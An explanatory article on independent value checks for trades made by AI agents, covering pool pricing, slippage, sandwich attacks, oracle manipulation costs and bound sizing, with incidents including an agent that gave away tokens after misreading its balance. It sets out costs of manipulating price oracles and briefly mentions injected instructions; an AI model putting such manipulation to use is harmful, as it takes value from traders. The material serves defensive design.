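# Independent price and value checks on trades made by autonomous AI agents

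## How an agent's trade reaches a market and where it can lose value

An economic sanity check tests whether what a trader is about to receive is worth roughly what the trader gives up, and it must run before the transaction becomes final. Shoppers do something like this without noticing when they decline to buy a paperback priced at $900. An AI agent, meaning a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through outside tools, may skip the comparison or get it wrong, so some developers put the check in separate code. The check is independent if neither the agent nor the venue or counterparty can alter its data or code. Independence matters because an agent that has misread a price may well misread it again when it reviews its own work.

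Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull opened trading to retail customers' AI agents during 2026, according to a comparison by the website Finder that Boston 25 News carried. All five leave the risk of a bad decision with the customer.

The best-documented losses come from blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. Small programs on them, called smart contracts, hold and exchange tokens. Two tokens recur below: ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and USDC, which tracks the US dollar. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, gives three reasons why mistakes do more harm here than in most software. Nobody can reverse a finalized transaction. Anyone who can sign with a wallet's private key controls its assets. Pending transactions are often public, so other traders can profit by acting first.

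### From instruction to settlement

Suppose the owner of a wallet tells an agent to put 500,000 USDC into ETH.

The agent first has to turn the user's request into parameters: which token to sell, which to buy, how much, and on which chain. LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent*, a description of a wallet toolkit by the company that makes it, lists ways this can go wrong. The agent may invent a plausible address, take "send 100" to mean 100 ETH when the user meant 100 dollars, or mishandle decimals and send a million times the intended amount. Decimals cause trouble because contracts count in whole numbers of a token's smallest unit, and the size of that unit varies by token. USDC has 6 decimal places, so 500,000 USDC goes into the transaction as 500,000,000,000, while ETH has 18. Many of these errors are harmless because the wallet doesn't hold enough and the transaction fails, but a wrong amount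 that the wallet can cover may go through.

Next a tool fetches a quote, which is a venue's estimate of what the trade would return if it executed now. Uniswap is an exchange that runs as a set of smart contracts. According to its *Swapping API Integration Guide*, the client sends the two token addresses and the amount, and gets back an expected output and a route. The guide recommends that developers who see a strange price check the units, the token's decimals, and the size of the trade relative to the market, and fetch a new quote if the old one is more than 30 seconds old. An agent that pauses to reason, or waits for its owner's approval, can easily take longer than that.

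A quote can also be accurate but offer a very poor price. If the only market available for the trade has almost no liquidity, the venue will correctly report how little the trade would return.

The Uniswap service then builds an unsigned transaction, and the wallet signs it. The transaction's core is a string of encoded data that the guide tells developers never to modify. Base's *Uniswap Plugin*, a tool for agents on the Base blockchain, follows this pattern by fetching the unsigned data from Uniswap and passing it on for execution. The agent therefore authorises an instruction that someone else's server wrote. Before the client broadcasts the transaction, Uniswap recommends checking that the data field isn't empty, that the wallet holds enough tokens, and that a simulated run doesn't fail. These tests check whether the transaction will work, but not whether the price is fair, so a swap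 at one-twentieth of the fair price can pass them. The guide separately advises developers to monitor price impact and warn users about it, but when an agent trades autonomously, there may be no one to read the warning.

Finally, the trade executes. On the simplest route, the signed transaction joins a queue and then trades against a pool of tokens. On other routes, the agent signs an order, and a solver (a firm or program that competes to execute users' orders) finds the tokens. Either way, the market can move between signing and execution.

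### What a pool pays

The pool in question is an automated market maker: a contract that holds reserves of two tokens and sells one for the other at a price set by a formula. The best-known formula keeps the product of the two reserves constant. Let x be the reserve of the token the trader pays in and y the reserve of the token the trader takes out. If the trader pays dx and receives dy, then, leaving fees aside, the rule is

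(x + dx)(y − dy) = xy

and solving for dy, as the lecture notes *Uniswap and Constant Product Market Makers (CPMM)* do, gives

output = y·dx / (x + dx).

In a pool with 1,000 ETH and 2,500,000 USDC, the starting price is the ratio of the reserves, 2,500 USDC per ETH. At that price, an agent spending 500,000 USDC would get 200 ETH. Under the constant-product formula, it gets 1,000 × 500,000 / 3,000,000, or 166.7 ETH, at an average price of 3,000 USDC each. The pool then holds 3,000,000 USDC and 833.3 ETH, so the next buyer starts from a price of 3,600 USDC.

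The share of the starting-price amount that a trader actually gets is x / (x + dx), which depends only on how big the trade is next to the reserve:

| USDC paid in | ETH at the starting price | ETH received | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 1.996 | 99.8% |
| 50,000 | 20 | 19.6 | 98.0% |
| 500,000 | 200 | 166.7 | 83.3% |
| 5,000,000 | 2,000 | 666.7 | 33.3% |
| 50,000,000 | 20,000 | 952.4 | 4.8% |

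The formula sets no limit on the size of a trade. If the trade is very large, the pool pays out slightly less than everything it holds. The last row resembles a trade in March 2026 in which about $50 million bought about $36,000 of tokens.

An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences between markets, can capture the value of the 33.3 ETH missing from the 500,000 USDC trade. If ETH still costs 2,500 USDC everywhere else, the arbitrageur can buy 166.7 ETH there for about 416,700 USDC and sell it into the pool for 500,000. That returns the pool to its starting state and earns the arbitrageur about 83,300 USDC, which is exactly what the agent lost.

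Splitting an order into pieces doesn't help if they go through the same pool one after another. *The Constant Product Formula* (Osterrieder, 2026) includes a student exercise proving that the total comes out the same. For example, the first 250,000 USDC buys 90.9 ETH and the second buys 75.8, for a total of 166.7, the same as a single order of 500,000 USDC. Splitting helps when the pieces go to different pools, or when arbitrageurs have time to refill the pool between them.

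Some pools don't follow this smooth curve. In newer designs, the people who supply the tokens choose the price range in which their tokens can be traded. A trade in such a pool may barely move the price at first, then move it sharply once the price enters a range where hardly anyone has supplied tokens. A small test trade is therefore a poor guide to how a large one will go.

### Price impact, slippage and minimum output

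The shortfall of 33.3 ETH is price impact, the amount by which a trade's own size worsens its price. Raydium's *Slippage and price impact*, the documentation of an exchange on the Solana blockchain, points out that anyone can compute price impact before sending the trade, because it depends only on the order and the state of the pool. Slippage is the difference between the quoted and executed outcomes, and nobody can know it in advance.

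Suppose that after the agent receives its quote of 166.7 ETH, another buyer spends 50,000 USDC before the agent's trade executes. The pool now holds 2,550,000 USDC and 980.4 ETH, and the agent's 500,000 USDC buys only 160.7 ETH. The slippage is 6 ETH, or 3.6% of the quote, in addition to the price impact already included in the quote.

Price impact can be measured in several ways. The agent in the example received 16.7% fewer ETH than the starting price implied, and paid an average price 20% above the starting one. Raydium defines price impact as the difference between the pool's price before and after the trade, which here is 30.6% (in ETH per USDC). A rule that blocks trades with more than 25% price impact would therefore pass or stop the same trade depending on which definition the programmer used.

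The standard protection against slippage is a minimum output, the smallest amount the trader will accept. If execution would return less, the transaction fails and the tokens stay where they were. Uniswap's *Swaps* describes this alongside a deadline after which the transaction can no longer execute. Software usually computes the minimum from the quote:

minimum output = quote × (1 − slippage tolerance).

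With a tolerance of 0.5%, the minimum in the example is 165.8 ETH, and the trade would fail if the other buyer got in first. That is good protection against a change in the market. But the calculation starts from 166.7 ETH and never from 200, so the 16.7% that the agent loses to its own size passes straight through. Raydium says as much when it describes the tolerance as a buffer around the price impact. (The same page later advises a warning when price impact exceeds the tolerance, because the transaction is then "almost certain to revert". On its own definitions that doesn't follow. A trade with 2% impact and 0.5% tolerance goes through happily if nobody else trades first.)

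Automatic settings can make matters worse by allowing the loosest tolerance on the worst trades. Raydium's software defaults to a tolerance of around 0.5% or twice the price impact, whichever is larger, so that big trades don't keep failing. Applied literally to the example trade, that rule would set a tolerance of 61% and a minimum output of about 65 ETH. An agent spending half a million dollars could then receive as little as $162,000 of ETH.

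Uniswap notes that web interfaces typically add warnings and default safety settings on top of the contracts. Its own interface warns users when price impact is unusually high. An agent that calls the contracts directly has only the protections its developer included.

### Sandwich attacks

In a sandwich attack, someone who sees a pending trade buys the same token just before it and sells just after it. The first purchase pushes the price up, so the victim receives fewer tokens, and the attacker keeps most of the difference. The University of Illinois (2025) compares the effect to a hidden cost on the trade.

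*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a small attack from 10 May 2025 that looks typical. A trader spent 0.83 ETH on an obscure token, RATO, immediately after an attacker had bought some. The trader received about 157.4 million units, but would have received 167.1 million without the attacker's purchase, so the attack cost the trader about 6%. The attacker made about $128.

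The minimum output limits how much a sandwich attack can take, because the victim's transaction fails if it would return less than that minimum. In the 500,000 USDC example, a tolerance of 0.5% exposes 0.8 ETH to an attacker, while the automatic tolerance of 61% exposes about 102 ETH.

On 12 March 2025, somebody made six swaps on Uniswap from USDC into USDT, another token that tracks the dollar, apparently with no floor on the output, and received $18,636 for $732,583. ForkLog's *Sandwich-attack victim swapped $732,583 for $18,636* (2025) reproduces a post claiming that the trader had allowed 100% slippage, which means a minimum output of zero. Kaiko's *Charting the Q1 market chaos* (2025) found that an attacker had sold nearly 20 million USDC into the pool just before one of the swaps, for 220,800 USDC. Oramas (2025), in *Money Laundering or a Costly Mistake?*, reports that the wallets involved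 followed unusual, similar paths and that some experts suspected money laundering. Whether or not the trade was a mistake, the contracts exchanged one dollar-tracking token for another, an ordinary pair on a major exchange, at under three cents on the dollar.

Traders can reduce the risk by sending transactions through private channels, which keep them out of the public queue. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an analysis on the forum of the research group Flashbots, reports that 85% of trades and 95% of trading volume use these channels. Some privately sent trades are still attacked. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) confirmed 2,932 sandwich attacks on such trades on Ethereum in November and December 2024, with a median loss of about $27 and a maximum of $2,745. *No Place to Hide* (2026) found that attackers of protected trades on Ethereum usually can't place their transactions close to the victim's.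 The median gap between the attacker's first transaction and the victim's was 58 transactions, compared with one in the public queue, and fewer of the attacks made money.

Some of the more alarming totals for sandwich losses are also wrong. The Flashbots analysis re-examined three attacks from March 2026 that accounted for about 99% of a month's reported attacker profits. For one, a public dashboard showed a loss of $1.79 million on a trade of $1.44. For another, the dashboard valued a worthless token at about $5 billion each, based on a single tiny swap. Repricing the three attacks cut the average cost per sandwiched trade from roughly $98 to $22. Sandwiches look like a modest running cost for an agent that sets a sensible minimum output, but they are dangerous when a large trade has a loose minimum. A value check can repeat the dashboard's error if it relies on the last trade in a market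 with almost no activity, because that price can be wrong by any factor.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 22 February 2026 an agent lost most of its paper wealth by giving away tokens, with no attacker or badly priced swap involved. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given the agent, named Lobstar Wilde, a Solana wallet holding $50,000 and an account on X. Strangers created a token in its name and sent it 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and gave it to people who begged from it online. Then a man asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent him all 52 million of its tokens.

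Pash, writing as pashpashpash, describes the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session had crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session, and the agent rebuilt its habits from old conversation logs, but not its knowledge of what the wallet held. It should have checked the balance before and after buying about $300 of tokens, but it checked only after. It saw 52 million and assumed it had just bought them all. The Finder comparison describes the incident as an agent misreading a plain-language instruction. Pash's account is more specific and he had the logs, but he is also the developer describing his own mishap.

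Pash valued the gift at $450,000. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, it was worth about $441,000 on paper, but the recipient sold all of it within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, probably because the market was too thin to absorb the sale. This is another example of price impact, with the recipient bearing the loss.

A check on the value leaving the wallet would have caught the error by multiplying the number of tokens by an outside price and comparing the result with the $320 the agent meant to give. A rough price would have been enough, since even the $40,000 the tokens sold for was 125 times the intended amount. Comparing the wallet's balances before and after the purchase would also have worked, because it would have shown that nearly all of the 52 million tokens were there already. A minimum output would not have helped, since a gift has no output.

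### Permission and value

Most of the controls that companies now sell for agent wallets are permission controls, which restrict what an agent may do without checking what it gets in return. With Coinbase's *Policy Engine*, for example, the wallet's owner writes rules, and the wallet signs only what a rule accepts. One example rule in the documentation accepts a transaction only if it sends at most 1 ETH to an address on an approved list. Circle offers lists of allowed and blocked addresses for its agent wallets. LambdaClass adds hourly and daily spending limits, and an emergency stop that by default halts the agent once it has spent half its initial balance. The guardrails in the Finder comparison are similar: separate accounts, limits on trade size, notifications, and customer approval.

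These controls check only the proposed transaction, so text that an attacker inserts into the agent's instructions can't affect how they judge it. A daily cap of $1,000 also limits the day's loss to $1,000, whatever the cause. The controls can catch a case like Lobstar Wilde's if the cap covers the token being sent. A limit on ETH, as in Coinbase's example, doesn't cover transfers of other tokens. A dollar limit across all tokens does, but it needs a price for each token and so includes a small value check.

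Checks on addresses, tokens and amounts can't detect a bad exchange. Suppose a policy lets an agent trade between USDC and ETH on Uniswap, up to 500,000 USDC at a time. The trade in the worked example complies and returns ETH worth about $417,000. If the agent instead sends the same 500,000 USDC to a pool that holds 10 ETH and 25,000 USDC, it receives 9.5 ETH, worth about $24,000. The starting price is still 2,500 USDC per ETH, and the trade still complies with the policy. It also passes a minimum-output check with 0.5% tolerance if the minimum is computed from that pool's own quote.

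A value check lets an agent buy the wrong token at a fair price or make a fair swap its owner never wanted. Only a permission rule would stop those trades. To stop the 24,000-dollar trade, a value check needs a source other than the quote to establish that 500,000 USDC should buy about 200 ETH.

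## Where an independent reference price comes from

A reference price is an estimate of market value that a check compares with a proposed trade's price. The usual sources are averages of a pool's price over time, feeds that combine prices from many reporters, quotes from competing venues, and prices on centralised exchanges, where a company matches buyers with sellers. A source is independent if no single fault or attacker could move both the reference price and the trade's price, so the same source can be independent for a trade on one venue but not on another.

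### A recipe that fails the test

The code in human.tech's *Portfolio Rebalancer Agent (EVM) with WaaP CLI* runs an agent that keeps about $1,000 of ETH in a wallet. Every 30 seconds, the agent reads the current ETH price from a Uniswap pool. At $2,700 or above, it sells enough ETH to bring the holding back to $1,000, and at $2,300 or below it buys. It computes a minimum output from that price, with a tolerance of 0.5%, and then trades in the same pool. The company presents this as convenient because the agent needs no outside feed and uses the price the swap will execute against. The design fails the independence test because the price used to check the trade comes from the pool where the trade takes place.

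A pool's current price takes no account of the size of the trade, so this method catches trades that are too large for the pool, which a minimum computed from a quote misses. In the earlier example, with 1,000 ETH and 2,500,000 USDC in the pool, an agent spending 500,000 USDC would demand at least 199 ETH. The pool would pay only 166.7, so the transaction would fail. But suppose someone has just pushed the pool's price to 5,000 USDC per ETH, and the agent is spending 10,000 USDC. The agent uses that price to set a minimum of 1.99 ETH and receives 1.994, so the check passes even though the agent has paid about double the market price.

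The recipe's strategy happens to reduce the problem because it sells after the pool's price rises and buys after it falls, so anyone who pushes the price usually gives the agent a better price. An agent that used the same code to buy ETH every Monday would not have this protection. *ERC-8377* (Firdani, 2026), a draft standard for swaps on Ethereum, requires the reference to be independent of the venue and never to be the current price of the pool where the swap executes.

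### What it costs to move a pool's price

Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, give the cost of such a push for constant-product pools. Let y₀ be the pool's starting reserve of the token the attacker pays in. To multiply the price by r, the attacker pays in y₀(√r − 1). The attacker gets tokens in return, but at worse and worse prices, and the loss at the market price is

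y₀(√r + 1/√r − 2).

In the example pool, an attacker must spend 1,035,500 USDC to double the price. The attacker receives 292.9 ETH in return, worth 732,200 USDC, and so loses about 303,300 USDC. An attacker who raises the price by only 10% loses about 5,700 USDC.

These figures assume that arbitrageurs correct the price before the attacker can trade back. If the attacker trades back first, the only cost is the pool's fee on each of the two trades, or about $1,000 for the doubling if the pool charges 0.05%. An attacker can do this by trading immediately before and after the agent, as in a sandwich attack.

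Combining several pools raises the cost of manipulation. With three pools like this one and no arbitrage between them, an attacker who wants to double the median price has to double the price in two pools, which costs about $607,000. Doubling the mean costs about $910,000, because the cheapest way is to double the price in all three. For extreme distortions, the mean is cheaper to manipulate, because the attacker can raise it by pushing one pool's price very high. Raising the mean a hundredfold costs about $38 million, against $40.5 million for the median. Müller and colleagues show that if arbitrage between the pools is instant and free, they behave like one large pool, so only the total depth matters and the choice between mean and median makes no difference.

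### Averages over time

A time-weighted average price, or TWAP, forces an attacker to keep a price distorted for longer than an instant. Each Uniswap v3 pool keeps a running total of the logarithm of its price, second by second. If a(t) is that total at time t, the average price between t₁ and t₂ is, as *Fee Implied Volatility on Uniswap v3* (2026) sets out,

P = 1.0001^[(a(t₂) − a(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)].

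Because the logarithm has base 1.0001, one unit is a price change of 0.01%. Averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean of the prices. *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake* (Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister, 2022) gives 30 minutes as the usual window, which is 150 Ethereum blocks of 12 seconds each.

If an attacker doubles the price for one block out of 150, the geometric mean rises by a factor of 2^(1/150), or 0.46%. An arithmetic mean would rise by 0.67%. The gap widens enormously for larger pushes. To raise an arithmetic mean by 20% using a single block, the attacker has to multiply the price by 31. With a geometric mean, the multiple is 1.2^150, about 750 billion. Holding the price for more blocks brings it down quickly:

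| Blocks with a distorted price | Price multiple that raises the 30-minute geometric mean by 20% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 750 billion |
| 2 | 870,000 |
| 3 | 9,100 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 30 | 2.5 |
| 75 | 1.44 |

Adams and colleagues, who worked for Uniswap's developer, estimated in September 2022 that the one-block attack would take 709 billion USDC in a major USDC/ETH pool, while a two-block attack would take $978 million. Ethereum had just changed how it chooses the computers that assemble blocks, called validators, which now learn their turns at least six minutes ahead. A validator with several blocks in a row can push the price in the first and reverse the trade in the last while shutting out arbitrageurs. The two-block attack needs three consecutive blocks because the reversal happens in the third. Someone running 1% of validators could expect three in a row about once every five months, and someone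 running 10% could expect three in a row 181 times a month.

The 709 billion figure also depends on people having supplied tokens to the pool at extreme prices. Adams and colleagues calculated that one more position of about $1.2 million, spread over a very wide price range, would add roughly $360 billion to the cost of the one-block attack. If nobody has supplied tokens at those prices, an attacker can cheaply push the price to the highest value the software allows. The forum thread *Median prices as alternative to TWAP* reports that a one-block attack can usually move a 30-minute average by up to about 70%, so averaging over a long window is weak protection when the pool is thin.

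A geometric mean is affected less than an arithmetic mean by price spikes but more by crashes, so ChainSecurity, a company that audits smart contracts, is only partly right that outliers affect it less. In an example from Hacken's *uniswap v4 truncated oracle*, ETH stands at $2,200 for four blocks and an attacker drives it to $500 in the fifth. The arithmetic mean is $1,860, while the geometric mean is $1,636. The geometric mean is the riskier reference here for an agent selling ETH, because a reference that is too low lets a poor sale through.

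*TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) describes a single-block attack on arithmetic averages that costs less than the multi-block attack used in earlier security estimates.

Averaging makes a reference price harder to manipulate but slower to follow the market. Suppose ETH falls by 10% and stays there. Fifteen minutes later, half of the 30-minute window still holds the old price, so the geometric mean has fallen by only 5.1% and is 5.4% above the market. At that point, the check may reject an agent selling at the market price because the sale looks 5% too cheap, and a buyer can overpay by 5% and still pass. The mean takes about 27 minutes from the drop to come within 1% of the market.

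A shorter window reduces the delay but lets more manipulation through. *ACon²* (2022) names a short window as the main cause of an attack on Inverse Finance, a lending service. An alternative is to use the median price within the window, which ignores any new price, true or false, until it has lasted for half the window. After the 10% fall, the median would stay 11% above the market for 15 minutes and then drop all at once. It also costs more to run on a blockchain than a TWAP. *Ormer* (2024) puts a median reading at about 310,000 units of gas, the measure of computation that Ethereum users pay for, compared with 100,000 for a TWAP.

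Another option is to limit how far the recorded price can move in one block. Adams and colleagues calculated that, with a limit of 2.5 times, an attacker would need to control at least 30 blocks to shift the average by 20%. Hacken describes a version of this limit for Uniswap v4.

### Feeds that combine many reporters

Most price oracles (services that supply prices to programs on a blockchain) mainly aggregate data from outside the blockchain, according to Müller and colleagues. Chainlink, a large provider, takes its ordinary crypto prices from at least three data companies, according to its *Data Sources*. Those companies draw on centralised exchanges, blockchain exchanges or both. A network of separately run computers monitors the data.

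According to Chainlink's *Decentralized Data Model*, the network writes a new price to the blockchain when the market has moved from the last one by more than a set percentage, the deviation threshold, or when a set time, the heartbeat, has passed. The Ethereum feeds shown on Chainlink's *Data Feeds* have thresholds between 0.25% and 2%. A feed with a 2% threshold can therefore be almost 2% off while working as designed, which is nearly $10,000 on a trade of 500,000 USDC. Chainlink's *Lower Heartbeat and Deviation Thresholds on Select Arbitrum Data Feeds* (2026) also announced tighter settings for nine price feeds on Arbitrum, including ETH and USDC, so a developer can't safely copy a setting from one chain to another or leave it unchanged for years.

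To distort such a feed, an attacker would have to move the price on enough exchanges at once, or corrupt enough of the companies and computers between those exchanges and the feed. No simple formula gives the cost, but it would be extremely high for ETH and may not be for an obscure token. Chainlink's *Selecting Quality Data Feeds* warns about assets with little volume, with different prices on different venues, or with most of their trading on one exchange. When one exchange dominates, several data companies may effectively be one source. If the agent also trades on that exchange, anyone who moves the price there will move the feed as well.

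Chainlink also offers what it calls state-price feeds, for which the data companies read the state of pools on a blockchain. If an agent trades in one of those pools, the feed would fail the independence test however many companies read the pool. Many small tokens have no feed at all.

### Quotes from other venues and centralised exchanges

An agent's software can also request quotes for the same trade from several venues. These quotes are current and account for the size of the order, but they are the easiest source to distort, since a venue loses no money by giving a false quote unless it has to honour it. Two services may also give matching quotes only because both would send the trade through the same pool.

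Comparing quotes finds the best available price, which may still be terrible. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) reports that in the $50 million swap of March 2026, the only quote to pass the system's verification was 150 to 200 times worse than the alternatives, and it set the order's limit price. Even the best alternatives would have lost about 90%. Comparing the quotes with the price for a small amount of the token would have shown that they were all bad.

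A centralised exchange can supply the reference price. This is usually the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer, which updates many times a second on a busy market. An attacker can shift the midpoint for long only by continuing to trade against everyone who wants to bring it back. The midpoint doesn't show how much anyone could buy at that price, but this suits a value check, which is meant to reveal the extra cost caused by the trade's own size.

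Small exchanges are a poor source of reference prices. Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* gives the example of an asset that trades on five exchanges, with 85% of trading on two of them. If an oracle takes prices from only the other three, an attacker can move the oracle's price without moving the price on the main market. An exchange can also go offline, and a smart contract can't query one directly, so somebody has to deliver the price to the blockchain. For the check to be independent, an agent that trades on Coinbase needs a reference price from another source.

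### Old prices and wrong units

A feed that has stopped updating still returns its last price. Checks usually guard against this with a staleness limit, which is the maximum age of a price they will accept. Chronicle Labs, another oracle provider, advises setting the limit according to how often the feed updates. If a feed has a heartbeat of one hour, a ten-minute limit will block trades whenever the market is calm, even though the price is still accurate to within the deviation threshold. A one-day limit would let the agent keep trading for most of a day after the feed has stopped updating.

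Firdani's draft requires an oracle that enforces a limit. The sample code that Ethereum Improvement Proposals publishes with it rejects prices that are too old, zero or negative. Setting the maximum age to zero turns the age check off, although it looks like the strictest choice. Firdani warns that an oracle with no limit can have the right interface and still silently break the rule.

The sample code also converts units:

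output in smallest units = amount × price × 10^(output decimals) / (10^(feed decimals) × 10^(input decimals)).

Suppose an agent is selling 200 ETH for USDC at $2,500, and the feed reports prices with 8 decimals. The reference value is 200 × 10^18 × 2,500 × 10^8 × 10^6 / (10^8 × 10^18) = 500,000,000,000 units of 0.000001 USDC, or 500,000 USDC. If the developer enters 18 decimals for USDC instead of 6, the reference is a trillion times too high and the check blocks every sale, so someone will soon notice the error. If the output token has 18 decimals and the developer enters 6, the reference is a trillion times too low. Every sale then passes, and the error may go unnoticed until the agent accepts a bad trade. Tests for a value check should therefore include trades it should reject.

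Getting the order of the two tokens wrong has a similar effect. In human.tech's recipe, the wrong setting turns a price of $2,500 into $0.0004. The company warns that the agent will then trade in the wrong direction. But with the recipe's own figures, the trade would fail, because the agent would try to spend up to $1,000 on ETH and demand about 2.5 million ETH in return.

A less visible unit error is to treat a dollar token as a dollar. If USDC fell to 90 cents, a check that used an ETH price in dollars would accept 500,000 USDC for 200 ETH, although the agent would receive tokens worth only $450,000. To prevent this, the check needs a second price feed for USDC.

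### When the sources disagree

Suppose three sources give ETH prices of $2,480, $2,500 and $3,600. The mean is $2,860, and using it as the reference price would let a buyer overpay by about 14%. The median is $2,500. With three sources, an attacker has to control two to move the median far. With two sources, the median is their average, and nothing shows which source is wrong.

A stricter rule uses the lowest price from any source when the agent buys ETH and the highest when it sells, so the trade has to pass against every source. With the prices above, 500,000 USDC would have to buy at least 201.6 ETH, less the check's tolerance. An attacker can't loosen this check without distorting every source, but a single faulty source can stop the agent from trading.

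The remaining choice is to refuse the trade when the sources' prices are too far apart. The median alone can't show this because, as *ACon²* points out, it includes no measure of uncertainty. A check might use the median but refuse the trade if any two sources differ by more than 3%. If the oracle fails, Firdani's draft has the swap either fail too or use an absolute minimum that the owner accepted in advance.

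Price sources tend to disagree most when prices are moving fast, so a rule that blocks trades when sources disagree stops an agent when its owner may most want it to trade. An agent topping up a long-term holding can wait an hour, but one selling to repay a loan before a lender seizes the collateral may lose more by waiting than by accepting a poor price.

### Mango Markets

In 2022 an attacker drove up the price of a token to borrow from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform. The platform valued the attacker's position at the inflated price and lent against that value. Chaos Labs, a firm that manages risk for lending services, calls this a classic price manipulation attack and reports that it emptied the platform of its assets.

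A reference price can match the market exactly and still fail as a check if an attacker has moved the market itself. Adding sources helps only if the attacker can't afford to move them too. Someone could use the same method against a trading agent by pushing up the price of a thinly traded token and then selling it to the agent at a price that matches every source.

### Aave's price limit

Aave is a lending service on Ethereum where borrowers deposit tokens as collateral. If the collateral's value falls too close to the debt, outsiders may repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. On 10 March 2026, a safeguard against false prices itself produced a false price and triggered liquidations that should not have happened. *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs' account on Aave's forum, explains the error step by step.

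The collateral was wstETH, a token whose value rises slowly against a related token, stETH, as staking rewards build up. A sudden jump in that exchange rate would suggest manipulation, so Aave caps the rate. The cap is a stored rate plus a fixed allowance for growth since the date recorded with it.

Chaos Labs ran the software that updated these two values. It calculated that the stored rate should be 1.2282, the true rate a week earlier, and that the date should change to match. But Aave's contract let the stored rate rise by at most 3% every three days, so it rose only from 1.1572 to 1.1919. The date had no such limit and changed by the full amount.

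Nobody had updated the stored rate for over a year, so the old cap included more than a year of permitted growth. The update raised the stored rate by 3% but left only a week of permitted growth. The new cap was 1.1939, about 2.85% below the real rate, and Aave valued everyone's wstETH at the cap.

That was enough to liquidate borrowers who had borrowed nearly as much as the rules allowed. Liquidators made about 499 ETH in profit from liquidations of roughly 10,938 wstETH across 34 accounts. Chaos Labs values the liquidations at $26 million, and Armani (2026), in *Dune Digest 050*, at roughly $27 million. Aave recovered about 141 ETH, and Chaos Labs proposed that Aave's treasury cover the rest of the borrowers' losses.

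The system changed two linked values under different rules and had no test that they still matched, so it is hard to defend Chaos Labs' position that the design was sound and the configuration was at fault. The firm accepted responsibility for the update when answering questions under its *Post-Mortem*, and conceded that writing the two values as a pair in this way is prone to error.

LlamaRisk, another risk firm that works for Aave, adds in its *Post-Mortem* that this was the first update from a newly deployed automated agent. It argues that a simulation, or simply checking that the new cap exceeded the current rate, would have caught the mistake before it reached the blockchain. Chaos Labs has since said it is adding such a check. LlamaRisk has an interest in the outcome because it wants the right to co-sign future updates, but its criticism holds. The cap was independent of any attacker,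 but nobody had compared it with the market.

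## How wide the price bound should be

A check has to allow some shortfall from even an accurate reference price, because the exchange charges a fee, the trade itself moves the price, and the reference is always a little out of date. The largest shortfall it allows is the price bound. The bound must be wide enough for the agent to trade, but not so wide that somebody else can take the difference.

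### The value ratio

The check compares the value coming in with the value going out:

r = (amount received × its reference price) / (amount given × its reference price)

The check accepts the trade if r is at least 1 − b, where b is the bound. In the constant-product example, an agent paid 500,000 USDC for 166.7 ETH when ETH cost $2,500 elsewhere. With USDC at $1, r is 416,700 / 500,000, or 0.833, so any bound tighter than 16.7% stops the trade. A gift has an r of zero and fails any bound below 100%, so a wallet meant to give money away needs a separate limit for gifts.

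A ratio well above 1 is also a reason to stop. If a trade appears to offer $600,000 of ETH for $500,000, one of the reference prices is far more likely to be wrong than the offer is to be real.

The same rule can set a minimum output. At the reference price, 500,000 USDC should buy 200 ETH, so a 3% bound sets the minimum at 194 ETH. The pool pays only 166.7 ETH, so the trade fails. If the software calculates the minimum from the pool's quote instead, a 1% tolerance sets it at 165 ETH, and the trade goes through.

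The quote is still useful when it is close to the reference price. Suppose a much larger pool quotes 199.4 ETH. A minimum set 3% below the reference price would let a sandwich attacker take up to 5.4 ETH, worth $13,500, while a minimum set 0.5% below the quote would limit the loss to about 1 ETH. The software can compute both minimums and use the higher. If that minimum exceeds the quote, as 194 exceeds 166.7, the trade will fail unless the market improves, and the software can save the network fee by not sending it.

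### Adding up the bound

A developer can build the bound from the reasons an honest trade falls short:

b = fees + allowed price impact + reference error + price movement before execution

For a trade in a liquid token, this might be

0.3% + 0.5% + 0.5% + 0.18% = 1.48%.

On 500,000 USDC, that allows a loss of $7,400 and sets the minimum output at 197 ETH.

The pool's fee is known in advance. The network's fee for processing the transaction is a fixed amount, so it doesn't fit well into a percentage. A $2 fee is trivial on a $500,000 trade but is 4% of a $50 trade. A check on small trades needs an allowance in dollars as well as a percentage.

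The developer has to choose the allowed price impact before seeing the trade. Software that sets the allowance to whatever impact the trade has will pass any trade, which is the flaw in Raydium's automatic tolerance. In the example pool, an allowance of 0.5% permits a trade of about 12,600 USDC. To spend 500,000 USDC within that allowance, the agent would need a pool holding about $100 million of USDC, or several pools at once. This part of the bound therefore limits trade size according to how much the market can absorb.

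The 0.5% allowance for reference error suits a feed that updates when the market has moved by 0.5%. For a feed that updates after a 2% move, the bound rises to 2.98%. A less accurate feed exposes the owner to larger losses both because it needs a wider bound and because the check measures losses against the feed's price rather than the market price. If the feed's ETH price is 0.5% too low and the agent is selling ETH, a trade can pass the 1.48% check while losing 1.97% of the true value.

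The last term covers movement between setting the minimum and executing the trade. Price changes tend to grow with the square root of time, so an allowance of three standard deviations is

3 × annual volatility × √(seconds waited / seconds in a year).

With 60% annual volatility and a wait of 30 seconds, this is 3 × 60% × √(30 / 31,536,000), or 0.18%. The table shows the whole bound for other waits and for a more volatile token, with the other three parts fixed at 1.3%:

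| Time before execution | Bound at 60% volatility | Bound at 150% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 1.41% | 1.58% |
| 30 seconds | 1.48% | 1.74% |
| 5 minutes | 1.86% | 2.69% |
| 1 hour | 3.22% | 6.11% |

An agent that waits an hour for its owner's approval would do better to fetch a new reference price than to accept a bound of 3% or 6%.

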